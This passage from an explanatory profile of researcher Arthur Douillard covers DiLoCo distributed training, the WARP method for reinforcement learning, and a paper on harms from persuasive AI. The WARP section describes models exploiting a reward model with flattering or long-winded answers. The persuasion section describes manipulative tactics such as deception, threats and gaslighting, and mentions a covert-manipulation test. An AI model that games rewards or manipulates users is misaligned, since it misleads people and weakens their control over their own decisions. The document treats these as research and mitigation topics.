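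But the first column shows a gain even with one worker. There is nothing to merge in that case, so the gain must come from the outer momentum alone, and data-parallel training inside a single data center could have the same benefit. Compared with DiLoCo with one worker, splitting training of the 2.4-billion-parameter model among eight workers still raises the loss by about 1.5%. The increase is 4% for the smallest model, so it shrinks as models grow.

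In the nanochat experiment, DiLoCo's loss after pretraining was at least 0.15 higher than with standard training. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 at the same model size and with the same number of workers. They synchronized more often and used different data, but their result makes it more likely that poor settings caused much of the larger gap in the nanochat experiment.

In September 2025, Ahmed Khaled, Kale, Douillard and others proved in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* that a well-chosen outer learning rate can compensate for a badly chosen inner one. They also proved that the best outer learning rate is sometimes above 1, which means moving the shared weights past the workers' average.

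### Training without waiting

Every version so far required all workers to take part in every merge. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, an ICML paper, calls the original exchange "brittle to stragglers and transient failures" and addresses this by letting the workers agree only approximately. Douillard's team removed the requirement that all workers take part in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), published in April, a month after he had moved to reinforcement learning for Gemini. He led the work with Rush, Donchev and Charles, and the advisers included Dean, Ranzato and McMahan.

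Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into learner units, each with its own copy of the model and its own data. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. It runs on ordinary processors, which the team considers much more stable than the accelerator chips. The model has 24 fragments, and one is due at every step:

1. Each learner unit trains without pause and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received the fragment.
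2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of units have reported. In most of the experiments the minimum is one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits slightly longer so that more units can join. The team calls this the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the units that reported, merges their changes, takes an outer step and sends out the result.
5. Each unit overwrites its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives, and continues training.

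Because some units do more work than others, the syncer gives each one a weight in the merge:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose one unit has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A slower unit that has taken only 12 steps with batches of the same size gets half the weight. A unit that has taken all 24 steps with half its chips missing, and therefore half the tokens in each batch, gets a quarter of the weight. The formula gives more weight to units that have processed more data, and to units with larger batches because their gradients are less noisy.

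The team also had to correct how outer gradients are merged. Gradients from different units pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancelled when averaged. If $M$ such gradients have equal length, their average is shorter by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$, which is four for 16 units. The syncer therefore averages lengths and directions separately and recombines them, except in the embedding layer, where plain averaging worked better. With 16 units, this method raised average accuracy from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests.

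The team showed why the grace window matters by training a small model on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest units were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team also added some artificial variation. Goodput is the share of computing time that goes into useful training.

| Rule for merging | Goodput | Text accuracy | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight units | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
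| Wait for one unit | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one unit, then a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the window, the syncer usually merged the work of a single unit, and the model was less accurate. A brief wait restored the accuracy while keeping all the chips busy.

After a short interruption, a learner unit resumes from its slightly outdated weights, and the regular stream of fragments brings it up to date. After a longer one, it copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy unit. The returning unit waits for a message from the syncer, notes the time stamp, and requests the copy. The healthy unit keeps training until it receives the message with the same time stamp, then sends the copy in the background. Meanwhile, the returning unit saves every fragment that arrives and applies them all once the copy is complete.

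The same procedure lets new units join in the middle of a run. In one test, a run with four units received twelve more for half of its total computation. Training time fell to 62% of the original, compared with 80% for data-parallel training with the same extra chips. When fewer chips were added, data-parallel training took longer than it did with no extra chips, because of the time it spent reorganizing.

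### Simulated failures and real runs

Douillard announced the method on DeepMind's website with a chart showing 88% goodput, against 27% for data-parallel training. These figures come from a simulation in which the team arbitrarily assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year. At that rate, a chip fails about every 26 seconds.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
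|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, all chips required | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 units | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 units | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The 27% is for a system that stops whenever a chip fails. An elastic system, such as the one Google described in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, pauses, drops the affected group of chips and continues with the others. The fairer comparison at 1.2 million chips is therefore between 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 58% for an elastic system. The gain is still large, but it shrinks to ten percentage points at 150,000 chips.

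The bandwidth figures in the announcement, 0.84 Gbps against 198 Gbps, are also simulated. They apply to a model with five billion weights in eight data centers, where each step takes one second and the chips spend 95% of their time computing. The lower figure is for Decoupled DiLoCo with compression to four bits, without which it would need 3.3 Gbps.

The accuracy figures come from real training runs on roughly a thousand chips, with simulated hardware failures. According to the announcement, slimmed-down versions of Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data-parallel training. The paper gives a more detailed comparison for models with five billion weights trained on one trillion tokens. With failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8% on text and 58.6% on images, while data-parallel training without failures scored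 70.1% and 58.7%.

In shorter runs, the models were slightly ahead on text but behind on images. The five-billion-parameter model was 2.1 points behind on images after 72 billion tokens, and a nine-billion-parameter model was 0.9 points behind after 141 billion. Since the five-billion-parameter model had closed the gap by one trillion tokens, longer training may remove most of the difference.

Decoupled DiLoCo also put three of the five-billion-parameter models through the later training stages that had gone badly in the nanochat experiment, and none of them collapsed. On arithmetic word problems, the data-parallel model scored 23.8%, while the DiLoCo models scored 35.4% and, for the one trained with failures, 28.7%. On a harder test of general knowledge, the data-parallel model scored 21.4% and the DiLoCo models 18.6% and 18.3%. These results don't show that either method is better, but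 they are strong evidence against the idea that DiLoCo does permanent damage in pretraining.

The most realistic test of distance used a different model, with 12 billion weights, and eight learner units spread over four regions of the United States, with links of 2 to 5 Gbps between them. Training ran about as fast as with all the units in one place. In the announcement, Douillard reported that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. However, the conventional run had to use the same slow links, and the team acknowledges in the paper that the comparison is "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth. For the four-region run, the team reported only the speed, not the model's accuracy.

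The largest model with published accuracy results has nine billion weights, and the team has not reported a real run on anything near a million chips. Neither the paper nor the announcement mentions a Gemini model trained this way. Douillard described the method as practical for "production-level" pretraining, but also as one of several approaches Google was exploring.

On August 19, 2026, Google added support for Streaming DiLoCo to MaxText, its open-source library for training language models, along with a tutorial for running it across groups of TPUs and over slow long-distance links.

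## Gemini reinforcement learning, other papers and public statements

Since March 2026 Douillard has worked on scaling reinforcement learning for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, according to his post of September 30, 2026, which is now known through reposts. In November his online profile read "Scaling raw Intelligence @ gemini". No known public document states his job title or his part in the work.

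The announcement of Decoupled DiLoCo on April 23, 2026 was still signed "Arthur Douillard and the DiLoCo team", at least three weeks after the new work began. The paper most likely described work that was largely finished by March, though he may have been working on both projects.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do this after pretraining, and scaling it means using more computation. Douillard had co-written a paper on the subject two years earlier.

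### WARP and the problem of drift

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to train a model by reinforcement learning without losing too much of what it had already learned. The name stands for Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies, where a policy is the model being trained. The first author, Alexandre Ramé, was Douillard's co-author on DyTox and had also joined DeepMind by then. Douillard was the ninth of ten authors.

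The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Because the training prompts cover a narrow range, the language model can forget abilities from pretraining, another case of catastrophic forgetting. The reward model also only approximates what people want. As the language model moves further from its starting point, it more easily produces answers that score well without being good, such as long-winded or flattering ones. Its answers can also become less varied.

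The usual remedy is a penalty for diverging from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the anchor. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the model trains on the adjusted reward

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become 20 times as likely as the anchor to write some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Ramé and his co-authors used as their measure of forgetting.

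With a fixed anchor, the penalty that keeps the model close to the anchor also limits its reward. Without any penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, a sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward soon stopped improving at about −0.62. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, it reached about −0.46 before it also stalled.

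### Three kinds of averaging

WARP starts by letting the anchor move. After every training step, the anchor takes on a small part of the current model:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}}\leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{anchor}}+0.01\,\theta_{\text{model}}$$

The starting weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. In effect, the penalty eventually limits how fast the model moves instead of how far it can go. In the experiments, the moving anchor gave more reward for the same divergence than any fixed anchor did.

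The next stage merges several models. The researchers train two or more copies separately from the same starting weights, each with its own moving anchor and with the prompts in a different order. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that two such runs made to the weights, and $\Omega$ the angle between them. WARP combines them by spherical interpolation, separately for each layer. With equal shares, this is

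$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{start}}+\frac{\sin(\Omega/2)}{\sin\Omega}\,(\delta_1+\delta_2)$$

The angle was close to 90 degrees. Suppose both changes have length 1. A plain average multiplies each by 0.5, which gives a result of length 0.71, closer to the starting point. Spherical interpolation multiplies each by 0.71 and keeps the length at 1. The merged model scored higher than either of the models it combined and higher than the plain average, but with slightly more divergence. Two years later, the Decoupled DiLoCo team corrected the length of its merged outer gradients for the same reason.

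Finally, WARP moves the merged model most of the way back to the starting weights, keeping 30% of the merged change. This lowers the reward somewhat but reduces the divergence by proportionally more. The result is the starting point for another round of all three stages.

Ramé and colleagues compared WARP with DiLoCo. The separate runs correspond to the inner steps, the merge to the combination of the workers' changes, and the move back to an outer step with a learning rate of 0.3 and no momentum. But WARP's models trained alone for 5,000 to 9,000 steps, compared with about 500 for DiLoCo's workers, and the purpose was to get a better model rather than to save bandwidth.

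### Results on Gemma, and what came after

The researchers tested WARP on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, and compared its answers with those of models from the French company Mistral. The table gives average scores, counting 1.5 points for "much better", 1 for "better" and 0.5 for "slightly better", with matching negative scores for worse answers.

| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
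|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

These comparisons matter more than the reward scores, because the reward model is reliable only near the starting point. Progress stopped after the third round. By then WARP had used two runs of 9,000 steps and four of 7,000, or 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as a single 9,000-step run. The table has no single model trained for that long, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug", since it lets developers use more computation to get a better model. The finished model is no larger or slower to use.

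The three-round model beat release 1.1 on all the standard tests. Scores rose from 55.6% to 66.8% on arithmetic word problems and from 25.6% to 31.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain on the MMLU exam questions was only 1.2 points.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) by Google's Gemma Team, Gemma 3, two generations after the model in those results, was trained with "improved versions" of WARP and two related methods in its reinforcement learning phase. One of the related methods, WARM, averages reward models instead of language models. Besides human preferences, the rewards now included the results of running the model's code and the known answers to mathematics problems, which a merely plausible answer is less likely to satisfy. The Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights scored 75.6% on MATH, compared with 31.0% for a larger model trained with WARP nine months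 earlier. Better pretraining and distillation from a larger model also contributed to the improvement, so it does not measure WARP's effect.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report doesn't name WARP, and it is unclear whether Gemma 4 still uses the averaging. Other work still uses a moving anchor. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) applies one to reinforcement learning for language models, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one to train a Gemma model with 9 billion weights on human feedback.

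### Harm from persuasive AI

In April 2024, two months before WARP, Douillard was the eighteenth of twenty authors on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out definitions and proposals and reports no experiments. No public source identifies his individual contribution.

They divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken their control over their own decisions.

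Either kind of persuasion can cause outcome harm, which comes from what people end up believing or doing. For example, an AI system might use accurate facts to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from how the system persuades, and in the paper's scheme only manipulation causes it. A system that frightened someone into a sensible choice would still have caused process harm.

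AI companies had mostly written rules about outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted to add protection against process harm, the harm of being manipulated, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People widely agree that manipulation is wrong, and a developer can look for it without tracing its effects through someone's life. People whose judgment has been undermined also tend to choose badly, so less manipulation should mean fewer bad outcomes. Chatbots add a risk because they can adjust to a user's replies and influence the user gradually over a long conversation.

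In the paper, El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of process harm, though they concede that the ranking is "not an exact science". Deception and openly manipulative tactics, such as threats or gaslighting, rank highest. Human-like presentation, building trust and rapport, and changing how a choice is presented fall in the middle. Personalization ranks lowest because fitting a true argument to a listener does no harm in itself, although personalization can make scare tactics more effective.

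The harder problem is separating the two kinds of persuasion, which they admit is difficult in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and also shames a client about their body. Any automatic filter would have to tell the two apart within one conversation.

To measure manipulation, they point to "Make Me Say", an OpenAI test in which a model tries to get its partner to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. They were also developing tests in which a model would try to talk paid participants into harmless acts, such as downloading a fake virus. Testers could also try to provoke manipulative answers and use what they found to improve the model.

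To reduce manipulation directly, a developer can instruct the model to avoid it, which is easy but unreliable. A developer can also use a classifier, a model that recognizes manipulative text, to block such text or supply a penalty during reinforcement learning. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Researchers might also look for signs of manipulation inside the network. This would not depend on people judging text designed to mislead them, but in 2024 most such methods had been tried only on small models.

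Human feedback is an imperfect safeguard against manipulation because raters may not notice it, or may like it, especially if it is flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could help raters spot it. WARP keeps a model from straying too far in pursuit of reward, but it does not solve this problem, because if raters prefer flattery, the reward model will give it higher scores from the start. Ramé and colleagues present WARP as one part of a broader approach to safety.

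### Public statements

Douillard's public statements are mostly about distributed training. He has written that asynchronous training, in which workers do not wait for one another, works in practice. The best published support for this is the Decoupled DiLoCo runs. In the April 2026 announcement, Douillard was more measured about the need for asynchronous training. He called tightly synchronized training "highly effective" for current leading models and described the difficulty as one that would come with future scale.

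Google's released models seem to fit that description. The Gemma Team trained Gemma 4 on 4,096 to 12,288 chips per model and combined the results from the copies of each model over the data center network, apparently in the conventional way. When hardware failed, training of the larger models resumed on fewer chips within seconds, so an asynchronous method would save less at this size.

He has also suggested that consumer-grade bandwidth may be enough for distributed training, and described eager updates as a step towards decentralized learning. The bandwidth claim is plausible, since some home connections can reach the 0.4 Gbps simulated for eager updates. Home hardware is less likely to be enough, because the simulation assumed a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each worker's copy would take up 200 gigabytes, before the extra memory that training needs.

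No known public statement by Douillard in his own name addresses AI risk, the regulation of computing power or open access to AI.

He has described progress in AI as "all about putting more flops in", meaning more of the arithmetic operations a computer carries out. This fits his current work on scaling reinforcement learning and WARP's case for using more computation after pretraining. His own results show that where the operations are used also matters, since going beyond eight workers brought very little improvement in the first DiLoCo paper.
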